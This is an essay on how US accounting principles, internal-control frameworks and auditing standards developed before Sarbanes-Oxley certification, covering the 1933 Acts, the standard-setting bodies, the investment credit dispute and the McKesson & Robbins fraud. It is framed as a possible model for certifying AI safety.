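# How accounting and internal control standards developed before Sarbanes-Oxley certification, and what that implies for AI safety

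## What does a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate say, and what does it rest on?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a US federal law on corporate accounting and auditing. Congress passed it in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. It covers companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The chief executive and the chief financial officer of each company must sign a personal statement about every annual and quarterly report.

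In a certification, a named executive declares that specified facts about the company are true and is personally liable if they are not. An attestation is a formal statement that something meets stated criteria. Either the company or an independent auditor can make an attestation, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act calls for one from each.

The certificate is short because it relies on earlier professional literature for most of its meaning. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the US rules for preparing financial statements. They determine, for example, in which quarter a company may count a sale as revenue. Generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) are the rules for conducting and reporting audits. Internal control means the procedures that give a company reasonable assurance that its records are reliable and that people follow its rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide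 to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) repeats two examples from federal statute: only authorised people can access the company's assets, and someone compares the recorded assets with the actual assets at reasonable intervals.

### The certificate under section 302

Section 302 of the Act, codified as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, sets out what the main certificate must say. Congress gave the SEC thirty days to turn these requirements into a rule, and the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) took effect on 29 August 2002. Officers may not make even inconsequential changes to the wording in the SEC's forms, and nobody may sign for them under a power of attorney.

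The officer first states that he or she has reviewed the report. The officer then states, based on his or her knowledge, that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make the rest misleading, and that the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's financial condition, results and cash flows.

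Executives certify less than the SEC (2002) suggested when it announced the new duty. It described them as certifying that their reports were "both accurate and complete", but the two clauses they sign about the report's contents cover only what they know. A finance chief who doesn't know that subordinates have hidden a loss has not made a false statement in either clause.

The clauses on controls have no such qualifier. The officers state that they are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", the channels through which information the company must legally publish reaches the people who write and approve the report. They state that they designed these channels so that material information would reach them, that they have evaluated whether the channels work, and that the report gives their conclusion. They also state that they have told the auditors and the board's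 audit committee about significant defects in internal control, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in internal control. An executive can still claim not to have known that a number was false, but he or she will have certified designing and evaluating the system that should have revealed it.

In 2003 the SEC revised the certificate so that officers also take responsibility for "internal control over financial reporting". FindLaw's *Securities and Exchange Commission Requires Internal Control Report for Annual Reports* records that the 2002 form had referred to "internal controls" without an SEC definition, which left executives unsure what they were certifying. Many people who wrote to the SEC could not see how the new term differed from disclosure controls. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and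 Certification of Disclosure* (2003) acknowledges that the two overlap substantially, but gives the example of a rule that two people must sign company cheques. The rule protects assets, so it is part of internal control over financial reporting, but a company might reasonably leave it out of its disclosure controls. Disclosure controls also cover non-financial matters, such as regulatory risk.

An officer who signs a false certificate can face SEC action and private suits for securities fraud. The SEC acknowledged that officers could already be held liable for reports they had signed, so the certificate's main civil effect is to make it harder for them to say that the report was someone else's work.

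As of August 2026, the rule *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), still requires a certificate with each annual and quarterly report. A domestic company therefore certifies four times a year. An SEC proposal would let companies report half-yearly instead, which would presumably reduce the number to two for those that chose to. *Should advisors even care if SEC green-lights semiannual reporting?* (Sagalow, 2026) considers how the proposal would affect investors.

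### The criminal certificate under section 906

The prison terms come from a different certificate, required by section 906, which became section 1350 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The same two officers must certify that each periodic report with financial statements "fully complies" with the reporting provisions of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and that the information in it fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results.

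That statement is not limited to what the officer knows, but the criminal penalties apply only if the officer knows that the report does not meet the requirements. Carelessness is not enough. An officer who knowingly certifies such a report faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer also acts "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years. The section does not define the difference, but in criminal law "willfully" usually means that the person knew the act was unlawful.

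A prosecutor must therefore prove that the officer knew of a falsehood, and this is where the certificate depends most on outside standards. An accounting rule determines which quarter a sale belongs in, so an officer can know that the company booked it in the wrong one. Without such a rule, it is much harder to prove that the statement was false, let alone that the officer knew it.

At first, companies met the section 906 requirement however they chose, some by sending the SEC a private letter. In 2003, after talks with the Department of Justice, the SEC made the certificate a public exhibit to the report. An American Bar Association committee had asked for confidentiality because it feared that plaintiffs would use the certificate to create liability that did not otherwise exist.

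### The two reports under section 404

Section 404 adds a fuller annual account of internal control. According to the SEC Historical Society's *A Political Hotbed*, Congress patterned it on a 1991 banking law that already required auditors of large financial institutions to examine such controls. Section 404(a) requires a report by management, and section 404(b) requires an attestation by the company's independent auditor.

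Under the SEC's 2003 rules, management must accept responsibility in its report for internal control over financial reporting, name the framework it used to evaluate that control, and state whether the control was effective at the end of the financial year. It may not merely write that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a problem. It must also keep documents that support its conclusion, showing how the controls work and how the company tested them. Asking staff whether the controls work is generally not enough.

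Internal control cannot be judged "effective" if it has even one material weakness. In 2003 the definition of a material weakness came from the auditing literature, where it meant a defect that left more than "a relatively low level" of risk that a material misstatement would go unnoticed. The SEC added a definition to its own rules in 2007, and a material weakness is now a defect that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go unnoticed.

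Even an "effective" system provides only reasonable assurance. Some companies tried to claim even less in their statements on disclosure controls, writing that there was "no assurance" the controls would work in all circumstances. SEC staff asked them to state, if true, that the controls were effective at the reasonable-assurance level.

Smaller companies are exempt from section 404(b), so many companies file management's report without the auditor's attestation. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to raise the threshold for its category of largest companies from $700 million to $2 billion of public float (the market value of shares in outside hands) and to exempt all other companies from attestation (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimates that the share of companies in the exempt category would rise from 64.6 to 80.8 per cent (Mondaq). The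 remaining 19.2 per cent, out of about 6,000 companies, account for 93.5 per cent of the public float, according to the National Law Review. The law professor George Georgiev objects in a comment letter (Georgiev (2026)) that going without attestation would become the default for public companies. Officers of the exempt companies would still have to certify, but without an outside opinion on their companies' controls.

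### Where the words get their meaning

Little of the vocabulary in these documents is self-explanatory, and the Act itself supplies few of the definitions.

| Words in the certificates and reports | What fixes their meaning |
|---|---|
| "Material" fact, "material" respects | Supreme Court decisions on what a reasonable investor would consider important |
| "Fairly present" | GAAP, with further elements that the SEC set out in 2002 |
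| "Material weakness" | Auditing standards in 2003; an SEC rule since 2007 |
| Controls are "effective" | A published control framework |
| The auditor's opinion | GAAS, which a new oversight board took over in April 2003 as its interim standards |

According to the SEC's 2002 release, Congress intended "fairly present" to set a standard of overall accuracy and completeness broader than GAAP. On this reading, fair presentation means choosing and properly applying appropriate accounting policies, giving information that reasonably reflects the underlying transactions, and adding whatever else investors need for a materially accurate and complete picture. The release cites *United States v. Simon*, a 1969 case in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of three accountants despite expert testimony that the accounts conformed to accepted principles. It also cites the SEC's 1992 order against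 the machinery maker Caterpillar, which had not told investors how heavily its profits depended on one Brazilian subsidiary.

An executive cannot defend a misleading report simply by showing that every entry followed the rules. The certificate still depends on rules, though, because GAAP settles most questions about a set of accounts. Where the certificate goes beyond GAAP, the SEC referred officers to passages on what makes a presentation fair in an international accounting standard and a US auditing standard.

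The certificate also rests on GAAS. Auditors once tested transactions in detail. As they came to rely on samples, they had to judge whether a company's controls were good enough to justify testing fewer items, and to test more where they were not. Auditing standards therefore came to include terms for describing controls and their defects, and the SEC drew on these terms in 2002 and 2003.

In October 2002 the SEC proposed to define internal control by reference to an auditing standard, AU section 319. Of the 25 commenters on the definition, 14 opposed it. Several pointed out that AU 319 helps auditors plan an audit but gives managers no criteria for deciding whether their controls are effective. The American Bar Association argued that companies could not implement the rule effectively without such criteria. The SEC accepted the point, and its final rule requires management to use a suitable,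 recognised framework.

### The test for a suitable framework

The SEC set criteria for an acceptable framework instead of writing one itself or letting companies write their own. The framework must come from a body that has followed due process, including broad distribution of the text for public comment. It must also be free from bias, permit reasonably consistent measurement, be sufficiently complete, and be relevant to the matter under evaluation. The SEC took these last four requirements, none of which is specific to accounting, from AT section 101, an attestation standard that auditors already applied to reports on many subjects.

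Due process concerns how the text was written. If a retail chain's finance department draws up its own checklist of controls, the checklist fails this requirement even if every item is sensible, because investors, auditors and other companies had no chance to object to what it contains or leaves out.

A biased framework favours one verdict before anyone has examined the company. For example, a framework that awarded points for each control in the procedures manual, and deducted none for controls that staff ignore, would favour a pass.

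Consistent measurement means that different people assessing the same company should reach roughly the same conclusion. "Cash is well managed" is too vague a criterion for two reviewers to apply consistently. If the criterion is that someone other than the cashier compares the ledger with the bank statement every month and follows up the differences, both reviewers can check the files to see whether it happened. The rule allows qualitative as well as quantitative measurement and requires only reasonable consistency, which leaves room for judgement.

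A complete framework leaves out no factor that would change the conclusion. In 1992 COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations, published the framework that the SEC chiefly had in mind. Critics, including the congressional audit agency then called the General Accounting Office, complained that management reports based on it did not adequately cover the safeguarding of assets, and COSO published an addendum in 1994. A fence around a warehouse shows why such an omission could matter. Normally the fence has no bearing on the accounts, because staff count the stock periodically and the books then reflect any theft. But if the company relies on running inventory records between counts, as it may for a quarterly report, a theft can make the stock figure wrong without anyone noticing. The fence is then a control over financial reporting, and managers using a framework that ignored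 it could judge the company's controls effective when its figures were false.

Relevance is the simplest requirement. A company can measure to the minute how fast its warehouse ships orders, and every reviewer will get the same answer, but the figure doesn't show whether the company recorded those sales in the right quarter. COSO's framework also covers efficient operations and compliance with laws in general. The SEC's rule uses only the part on financial reporting, partly because auditors had not traditionally tested anything broader.

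The SEC's test for a suitable framework was met by COSO's, and the SEC also named a Canadian and a British framework as suitable. The test was not strict, because "reasonably" and "sufficiently" leave a lot of room for judgment, and it would be unfair to hold another field to a stricter one. But in 2003 an executive who had to call controls effective could at least use a published framework to assess them, and so could the auditor who checked that assessment.

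How did accounting develop such texts for its figures and audits as well as its controls? And if the head of an AI company had to certify that its models were safe, is there anything comparable to base that certification on?

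## How did accounting principles become generally accepted?

American companies published accounts for decades before anyone wrote down general rules for preparing them. At first, "generally accepted" was a literal description. A method became an accepted principle because many companies used it and their auditors did not object. Between 1917 and 1973, accountants and regulators turned these habits into written standards that the SEC would enforce. From 1933, well before that work was finished, executives and auditors could face lawsuits over the accounts.

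### A pamphlet for borrowers and letters to a stock exchange

In 1917 the American Institute of Accountants, the auditors' professional body, wrote a memorandum on balance sheet audits for the Federal Trade Commission. The Federal Reserve Board published it as *Uniform Accounting*, for companies seeking bank loans. Despite the title, it was mostly a list of auditing procedures from an internal Price Waterhouse document, according to *Some Reflections on Standards Setting* (Ball, 1989). Its accounting content amounted to a request for a balance sheet and three years of profit-and-loss figures.

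Companies largely decided for themselves how to arrive at those figures. Carman Blough, who became the SEC's first chief accountant in 1935, recalls in *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States* (1967) that companies in the 1920s commonly raised the recorded value of their land, buildings and machinery, sometimes without an appraisal. Auditors usually asked only that the company disclose the increase.

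After the 1929 crash, the New York Stock Exchange wanted better accounts from its listed companies, and the American Institute of Accountants appointed a committee to help, chaired by George O. May of Price Waterhouse. The Institute later published the letters between the committee and the Exchange in a pamphlet, *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934), which accountants generally regard as the first milestone in the development of accounting principles.

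In its main letter, of September 1932, May's committee explained how much discretion the accepted methods left to companies. Everyone agreed that a company should charge the cost of a factory against profit over the factory's useful life. But companies could spread the cost in several respectable ways, and the charge for a given year could differ by a hundred per cent or more depending on the method.

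Valuing unsold goods was as much of a problem. The usual rule was to value them at cost or market price, whichever was lower, but a company could apply it to each product or to the total. Suppose a company holds two products that each cost it $100, and their market prices are now $80 and $130. It would value its goods at $180 if it applied the rule to each product and at $200 if it applied the rule to the total, and the second method would make its profit $20 higher. The committee wrote that such details frequently decided whether a company showed a profit or a loss.

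May's committee saw two remedies. An authority could impose detailed rules on every company of a given type, as regulators had done for the railways. Or each company could keep choosing its own methods within broad limits, provided it disclosed them and kept to them from year to year. The committee thought the case against the first remedy "overwhelming" for industrial companies, because few methods were clearly better than their rivals. An investor who knew which method a company used, and that it had not changed, could follow the company's progress well enough. But knowing this didn't help an investor compare two companies, and that became the main complaint against accounting in the 1950s.

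Only five rules seemed firm enough to recommend to everyone:

1. A company may not count a profit as income before it has realised the profit, normally by making a sale.
2. It may not charge expenses to capital surplus (such as money that shareholders paid in above the face value of their shares) to spare its income.
3. A parent company may not treat as its own earnings the profits that a subsidiary made before the parent bought it.
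4. A company may not count dividends on its own shares as income.
5. It must show separately any money that its officers, employees or affiliates owe it.

The first four closed off particular ways of inflating profit, and the fifth made loans to insiders visible.

These rules became "accepted" informally. In January 1933 the exchange's president wrote to listed companies and asked them to have their auditors answer six questions. One was whether the company's system conformed to "accepted accounting practices", and in particular to the five principles. Nine leading audit firms replied jointly that they agreed with all five, but warned that a yes to that question would not mean that their clients used similar methods, even within one industry. In October the listing committee of the New York Stock Exchange (1933) reported that most companies with regular auditors had replied, and declared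 the principles "so generally accepted that they should be followed by all listed companies". Six accountants had drafted the rules and the companies' own auditors had endorsed them, but nobody had consulted the public.

Even so, the five rules were still in the accounting literature in 1989, when Ball wrote that they had "held up amazingly well". The correspondence also gave auditors a new standard statement that accounts followed "accepted principles of accounting". The full phrase "generally accepted accounting principles" first appeared in an Institute report of 1936, according to Moussalli's timeline in the *Journal of Accountancy*.

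### Liability before principles

Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933, five months before the exchange declared its five principles accepted. A company that wanted to sell securities to the public had to register them and file financial statements with an independent accountant's report. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors had to sign the registration statement. If it contained a material falsehood, investors could sue the company, everyone who had signed, the other directors and the accountant. Individuals had a defence if they had investigated reasonably and believed the statement true. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and extended registration to companies whose securities already traded on an exchange.

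So nearly seventy years before Sarbanes-Oxley, when the profession had agreed on only five rules, executives were already signing financial statements at their own risk. Blough writes that fear of the penalties and a sluggish market kept most companies from offering securities in the first year. Registrations picked up in 1935 as the fears eased and the market improved. Because both changed together, we can't tell from his account how much of the early reluctance came from fear of liability.

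Most public companies already had auditors before the Acts, according to *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021), which uses annual reports spanning several decades. The Acts changed the content of audits more than the number of audits.

It also gave outsiders more information. In the first half of 1935, more than 2,500 listed companies filed registration statements, each with at least three years of income statements and more detail than most had ever published. Over 600 at first refused to make public their sales and cost of goods sold. The SEC held hearings, where investors and analysts explained why they needed the numbers, and rejected the companies' objections.

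Anyone could now buy copies of the filings for ten cents a page. Analysts, bankers and journalists compared them and found how differently well-known companies accounted for the same things. Blough credits these comparisons with much of the pressure for common principles over the next thirty years. The legal duty came before the common principles, and the resulting filings showed where rules were missing.

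The SEC itself made one rule, which was that companies could not revalue their assets upward. One of its first commissioners had investigated the utility holding companies for the Federal Trade Commission and had seen how inflated asset values hurt investors in the crash. He persuaded his colleagues to reject upward revaluations, starting with their first case. Blough remarks that the accounting profession never had the chance to consider the question for companies that filed with the SEC.

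### "Substantial authoritative support"

Two commissioners, both lawyers, wanted the SEC to write a complete set of principles, but their colleagues opposed the idea or were unconvinced. Blough argued that accountants dealt with these problems daily and should solve them. In the autumn of 1937, however, he warned the Institute that if the profession did not reduce the differences, the SEC would. In April 1938 the SEC gave the profession the chance to do so in a one-paragraph policy, Accounting Series Release No. 4.

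Under the policy, the SEC first asked whether an accounting method had "substantial authoritative support". If it did not, the SEC presumed that the accounts were misleading, even if a footnote explained the method. A carmaker that valued unsold cars at their selling price and disclosed this in a footnote would still fail this test. If a method had support but the SEC preferred another, the company only had to explain its method in a footnote, unless the SEC or its chief accountant had already published a contrary view.

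The release did not specify who counted as an authority or how much support was substantial. The SEC kept those decisions for itself. But formal recommendations from the Institute would be good evidence of support, so accountants now had a reason to write them.

### Three standard-setters

Three bodies have written accounting principles for American companies since then.

| | Committee on Accounting Procedure | Accounting Principles Board | Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) |
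|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1939–1959 | 1959–1973 | Since 1973 |
| Members | 21, all certified public accountants; mostly audit firm partners, with two to four academics | 18 for most of its life, all Institute members; mostly audit firm partners, with a few from universities and business | 7; at first four from audit practice and three from elsewhere |
| Staffing | Part-time members, very small staff | Unpaid part-time members; 18 Institute staff by 1972, including clerical staff | Full-time salaried members with their own research staff |
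| Independence | Members kept their firms and clients | Members kept their firms and clients | Members give up other business ties |
| Output | 51 bulletins | 31 opinions and 4 statements | 102 standards by September 1989 |
| Why it ended | It would not choose between rival accepted methods | Slow research, disputed opinions and doubts about independence | Still in operation |

The Committee on Accounting Procedure began as an informal group of large audit firms. The firms thought that if they agreed on principles and applied them to their many clients, the SEC would have to treat those principles as authoritative. They moved the project into the Institute and split the cost of its first years equally.

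At its first meeting the Committee considered writing a comprehensive statement of principles. Members estimated it might take five years and feared the SEC would lose patience first. So they chose to deal with the most urgent disputes one at a time or, as they put it, to "put out the brush fires before they created a conflagration". They tried to write a general statement in 1949, disliked the result, and in 1953 published a revision of their earlier bulletins instead.

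The bulletins were not directly binding. A company could depart from one if it was willing to justify doing so, although the SEC's staff tended to insist on compliance. Zeff (2001), in *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program*, finds that the Committee's more fundamental problem was its reluctance to ban methods that companies already used. *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (1972), by a study group that the Institute appointed after becoming the AICPA, reaches the same conclusion. The Committee eliminated some questionable practices, but it did not try to ban widely used methods, even those that conflicted with its own advice. If a method is acceptable because companies use it, a committee that only identifies accepted methods cannot eliminate one that companies want to keep.

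In 1957 Leonard Spacek, the managing partner of Arthur Andersen (the firm that later audited Enron), accused the Committee of giving way to industry on an important principle without public discussion. The Institute appointed a panel, which found after six weeks that there had been no improper influence. The Institute's leaders then tried to expel Spacek and failed. But its incoming president, Alvin Jennings, agreed that the Committee was not working well, and the Institute replaced it in 1959.

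The Accounting Principles Board was designed to rely on research. Scholars would identify a few basic assumptions, derive broad principles from them, and then derive detailed rules from the principles. According to Ball, Board members at first expected the researchers to find the true answers, which the Board would then approve. Early meetings could be as short as half a day.

The plan failed its first test in 1962, when the Board rejected a proposal by two Berkeley professors, Robert Sprouse and Maurice Moonitz, as "too radically different" from current practice. The professors wanted companies to value their goods and equipment at what it would currently cost to replace them. Zeff (1999), in *Evolution of the Conceptual Framework for Business Enterprises in the United States*, records that nine of the project's twelve advisers published comments, eight of them lukewarm or hostile. The sternest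 critics included the SEC's chief accountant and two of his predecessors. According to Zeff, the professors thought their job was to argue for the best accounting, but most Board members had wanted a justification of existing practice.

Most of the later research studies were late. According to the AICPA study group, the Institute had authorised 24 studies by August 1967 and had published 11 of them by the end of 1971. The Institute took 26 months to choose an author for a study of inventory pricing. After 1968 the Board issued eight major opinions, five of them without a published study to draw on. Like its predecessor, the Board dealt with disputes as they arose, and one of the first disputes nearly ruined it.

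### The investment credit

In 1962 the Kennedy administration wanted companies to invest more. That October, the Revenue Act cut a company's tax bill by a percentage of what it spent on new equipment. The Board had about two months to decide how companies should show the saving in their 1962 accounts.

Suppose a company buys a machine for $1,000,000 that will last ten years, and a 7 per cent tax credit reduces its tax by $70,000. The "flow-through" method treats the credit as a cut in the first year's tax, which adds $70,000 to that year's profit and nothing afterwards. The other method treats the credit as a discount on the machine and spreads the benefit over the machine's life, which adds $7,000 to profit in each of the ten years. If the company would otherwise have earned $500,000 in the first year, it reports $570,000 under the first method and $507,000 under the second, though it has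 the same amount of cash either way.

These figures leave out a provision of the 1962 law that reduced the machine's cost for tax purposes by the amount of the credit. The company could therefore deduct only $930,000 over the ten years. At the 52 per cent corporate tax rate of the time, losing $70,000 of deductions would add $36,400 to its later tax, so only $33,600, or 48 per cent of the credit, was a lasting saving. Some accountants therefore favoured a third method, which added the $33,600 to profit at once and set aside the $36,400 for the later tax.

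In December 1962 the Board ruled that companies must spread the credit over the machine's life. Fourteen of its twenty members voted in favour, the minimum for the required two-thirds majority. *Accounting Treatment of Investment Tax Credit on Corporate Financial Statements* (Barr, 1963), a paper by the SEC's chief accountant, reports that all six dissenters would also have allowed the 48–52 method. They thought the credit was in substance a reduction in tax, while the majority thought it reduced the cost of using the machine.

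Four of the dissenters came from the eight largest audit firms, and three of them said their firms would not follow the ruling, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*. Companies and government officials complained that managers would invest less if they could not show the benefit immediately.

The SEC (1963) settled the matter on 10 January by accepting either the Board's method or the 48–52 method. It allowed full flow-through, with the whole $70,000 taken at once, only for regulated businesses such as utilities, and only where their regulators authorised or required it. For everyone else, the Board and the SEC still agreed that full flow-through was unacceptable, although histories often say that the SEC accepted flow-through at this point.

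The Revenue Act of 1964 then removed the reduction in the machine's tax cost, so the whole $70,000 became a lasting saving and the argument for setting part of it aside disappeared. In March 1964 the Board gave in and accepted flow-through. In fifteen months, the most that an ordinary company could add to its first-year profit from the machine had risen from $7,000 to $33,600 and then to $70,000. Spacek, by then a member of the Board, dissented. He complained that neither the Board nor the SEC had shown any concern for investors, and that they had approved "accounting of the type that precipitated the 1929 financial crisis".

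The Board tried again to impose a single method in 1967 and 1971. The second time, Congress stopped it by passing a law that barred federal agencies' reporting rules from requiring a company to use any particular method for the credit.

After March 1964, two executives whose companies had bought the same machine could sign accounts with first-year profits $63,000 apart, and both would have followed GAAP without making a false statement. Executives can still use a standard that permits two answers to determine what they may sign, provided that the report discloses the choice, but investors learn less from the report.

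### What changed in 1973

The Board never recovered its authority. Its two 1970 opinions on mergers and goodwill were so controversial that three of the eight largest firms told the Institute they had lost confidence in the Board. The Institute then asked Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to lead the study group that reported in 1972.

Wheat's group first considered whether the government should write the standards. The strong argument in favour was that accounting standards had much the same effect as law, so people who answered to Congress and had no clients should write them. But the group thought government bodies might be more open to political pressure, and gave the 1971 law on the investment credit as an example. It also pointed to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had failed to modernise railway accounting. Besides, many businesses did not report to the SEC. The New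 York and American stock exchanges and the SEC itself preferred a private body.

But the group wanted a different kind of private body. It proposed seven full-time, salaried members with no other business ties, appointed by trustees who would also raise the money. The estimated cost was $2.5 million to $3 million a year, not much more than the old Board's true cost. Audit firms had covered most of that cost with partners' time. The Institute was spending about $668,000 a year on the Board in cash, but members and their assistants also gave some 40,000 hours, which the group valued at $2 million.

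The FASB began work in 1973. For a major standard, it appointed a task force, published a paper on the issues, held a public hearing, and published a draft for comment before issuing the final text. The FASB's predecessor had begun to publish its drafts regularly only in the mid-1960s and to hold hearings only in the early 1970s. The FASB opened its meetings to the public in 1978.

In December 1973 the SEC applied its 1938 policy to the FASB. The *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973) treated methods that the FASB prescribed as having substantial authoritative support and contrary methods as having none. The old Board had lacked this backing in 1963, when a company could cite several large audit firms as authority for ignoring a Board opinion. Now the SEC would presume that a company's accounts were misleading if they departed from an FASB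 standard, whatever the footnotes disclosed.

The SEC still kept its legal power to set accounting rules, and it might accept a departure from a standard if, in unusual circumstances, following it would mislead investors. The surviving bulletins and opinions of the two earlier bodies kept the same authority until the FASB replaced them, so the GAAP of 1973 was largely inherited. A law review note, *SEC Accounting Series Release No. 150*, criticises the SEC for issuing the policy without first asking for public comment.

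The FASB also returned to the theoretical work that its predecessors had abandoned. One of its first seven projects, on the objectives of financial reporting, grew into what it called the conceptual framework, a set of statements about what accounts are for and what their basic terms mean. These statements guide FASB members when they write standards, but do not directly change what companies do. Ball writes that members of the old Board often disagreed because some began from the balance sheet and others from the income statement, and they had never agreed on what they were trying to achieve. The framework was meant to solve this problem.

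The investment credit shows how that could happen. A company that spreads its $70,000 credit over ten years still has $63,000 to carry forward at the end of the first year. Someone who starts from the balance sheet will ask what that $63,000 is, since the company doesn't owe it to anybody, while someone who starts from the income statement will ask which years benefit from the machine and be content to leave the rest for those years. An agreed definition of a liability would have given the members a common starting point, though it would not have ended the lobbying.

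It is uncertain how much the framework has helped. The FASB published six concepts statements between 1978 and 1985, and Zeff wrote in 1999 that their influence on its standards was still unclear. The profession had already been issuing standards for almost forty years when the first statement appeared. Wheat's group was not troubled by setting standards without a framework. It argued that accounting rests on conventions, not natural laws like those of physics, so a standard is good if it helps accounts serve their purpose.

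### Improvement or capture?

In 1967 Blough wrote that accounting had improved steadily, and that he could not understand how anyone who knew the accounting of the early twentieth century could deny it. He was hardly neutral, having been the SEC's chief accountant, a member of the Committee on Accounting Procedure and then the Institute's director of research, but much of the evidence supports him. By then, investors could see a company's sales, and companies could no longer raise the stated value of their factories whenever they liked. Blough added that when the Institute had stated a position clearly, companies had usually adopted it almost at once.

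Others thought that companies had repeatedly chosen the accounting standards by which they were measured. In December 1976, the staff of a US Senate subcommittee made a similar argument in a study called *The Accounting Establishment*, and that year's congressional inquiries ended with a recommendation that the government take over standard-setting. The Financial Accounting Foundation (1977), whose trustees appoint the FASB, replied that fewer than two of the study's 1,760 pages covered the FASB's standard-setting. It added that the FASB had already abolished some of the practices criticized in the study.

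Ball also doubted that clients had controlled the members of the old Board. An audit firm's clients disagreed with one another, so a partner could not please them all, and some members supported methods that they had previously forced on unwilling clients. This argument is fair for many technical questions but less convincing for the investment credit, where corporate managers overwhelmingly wanted the same thing and got it. The Treasury and many members of Congress also supported them, so the outcome was not a victory for companies alone.

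I think both readings are right about different rules.

Accountants made fast progress against practices that hardly anyone would openly defend, such as counting a profit before a sale, but little when two methods each had serious defenders and one showed profit sooner. The FASB's independence did not end these disputes over methods. Zeff (2021), in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*, finds that the SEC respected the FASB more than its part-time predecessors and intervened less. But from the 1990s, companies and banks that strongly opposed a standard increasingly asked members of Congress to make the FASB back down. Lobbying also occurred in Britain and was directed at the international standard-setter, as Zeff (2025) describes in *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards*.

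## How did auditors agree on standards, and who enforced them?

Accounting principles determine how a company values the goods in its warehouse, but an auditor also has to check whether the goods are there. Until 1939, many American auditors relied on the company's own records for this. A fraud at a drug company made them change their procedures within months, and over the next fifteen years they wrote general standards for their work. From March 1941, the SEC required auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", more than seven years before the profession adopted a text that defined the phrase.

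### The McKesson & Robbins fraud

McKesson & Robbins was a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, who called himself Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Two of his brothers worked for the company under false names, one as assistant treasurer and the other as head of shipping, receiving and warehousing. *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) includes the SEC's December 1940 summary of how the brothers operated.

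The company claimed to trade crude drugs abroad from its offices in Bridgeport, Connecticut. On paper, it bought them from five Canadian suppliers, which kept the goods in their own warehouses until an agent, W. W. Smith & Company, sold them to foreign customers. A Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, supposedly paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either invented or shell companies, and a fourth brother managed their offices and mailing addresses. The customers were real companies, but they had not done this business with McKesson.

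Suppose the brothers recorded buying drugs for $100,000 and then selling them for $110,000. The books would first show $100,000 of inventory, then a customer's debt of $110,000 and a profit of $10,000. The brothers could then forge a notice that Manning had collected the debt and record the fictitious money as payment for the next purchase. Each round would make the company look richer. In 1937 they invented $18.2 million of sales and $1.8 million of gross profit.

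At the end of that year the company reported assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. About $10 million of this was inventory and $9 million was receivables, money that customers supposedly owed. A confidential summary that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members gives the reported totals as $44.3 million for inventory and $25.8 million for receivables, so more than a fifth of the inventory and about a third of the receivables were false.

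Price Waterhouse had audited Coster's businesses for fourteen years. Its staff read the agency contract, a guarantee from Smith's parent company and a credit report on that parent. They compared inventory prices with invoices and trade journals, and traced customers' payments to Manning's monthly statements. After 1934, when the drugs had supposedly moved to Canada, they received letters directly from the five suppliers confirming the quantities in storage. The contract, credit report, statements and letters were worthless or forged.

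The auditors did not inspect the drugs or write to the customers. They discussed the letters with Coster, who asked them not to send any. They also thought letters unnecessary because the foreign accounts looked excellent. Customers had paid large sums soon after the year-end, there were no bad debts, and Smith had guaranteed the company against losses of up to $900,000.

The whole 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, according to the Institute's summary. The SEC found that the auditors spent some 97 per cent of their time on the honest parts of the business, which had about 70 per cent of the reported assets. On those figures, the two units with the fraud received roughly 600 hours, though they had about 30 per cent of the reported assets.

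The SEC called twelve accountants from other firms as expert witnesses and concluded that the audits had largely followed the procedures the profession then considered mandatory. It blamed the auditors for not being vigilant and inquisitive enough in carrying out those procedures. It also found that inspecting inventory and confirming receivables, which many firms did but the profession treated as optional, should have exposed the fraud.

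Price Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could detect a conspiracy led by the company's own president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of trying. Others suggested that only a check of every transaction would have worked. The SEC replied that a complete check would only have had the same staff examine more forged documents. The auditors needed evidence from outside the company's records.

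### Counting the inventory and writing to the customers

The idea of asking customers what they owed was at least twenty years old. Before the First World War, bankers already wanted auditors to examine receivables and inventories carefully. But under the profession's 1918 guidance, auditors were to confirm receivables only "if time permits and clients do not object" (Sriram and Vollmers, 1997, *A Reexamination of the Development of the Accounting Profession*), and Coster had objected to confirmation.

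The council of the American Institute of Accountants approved new procedures on 9 May 1939, five months after the fraud came to light, and the members approved a revised version in September. The revised version became the first statement in the Institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). Where "practicable and reasonable", auditors now had to attend the company's inventory count and judge whether it was done properly, if inventory was material, and confirm receivables directly with customers, if receivables were significant. An auditor who could have done these things but did not had to disclose that as an exception in the audit report.

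For goods held in public warehouses or by other outside custodians, the auditor could still accept a letter from the custodian. Price Waterhouse had received forged letters of this kind in the names of the five Canadian suppliers. The statement therefore called for further inquiries if the goods were a significant part of the company's assets.

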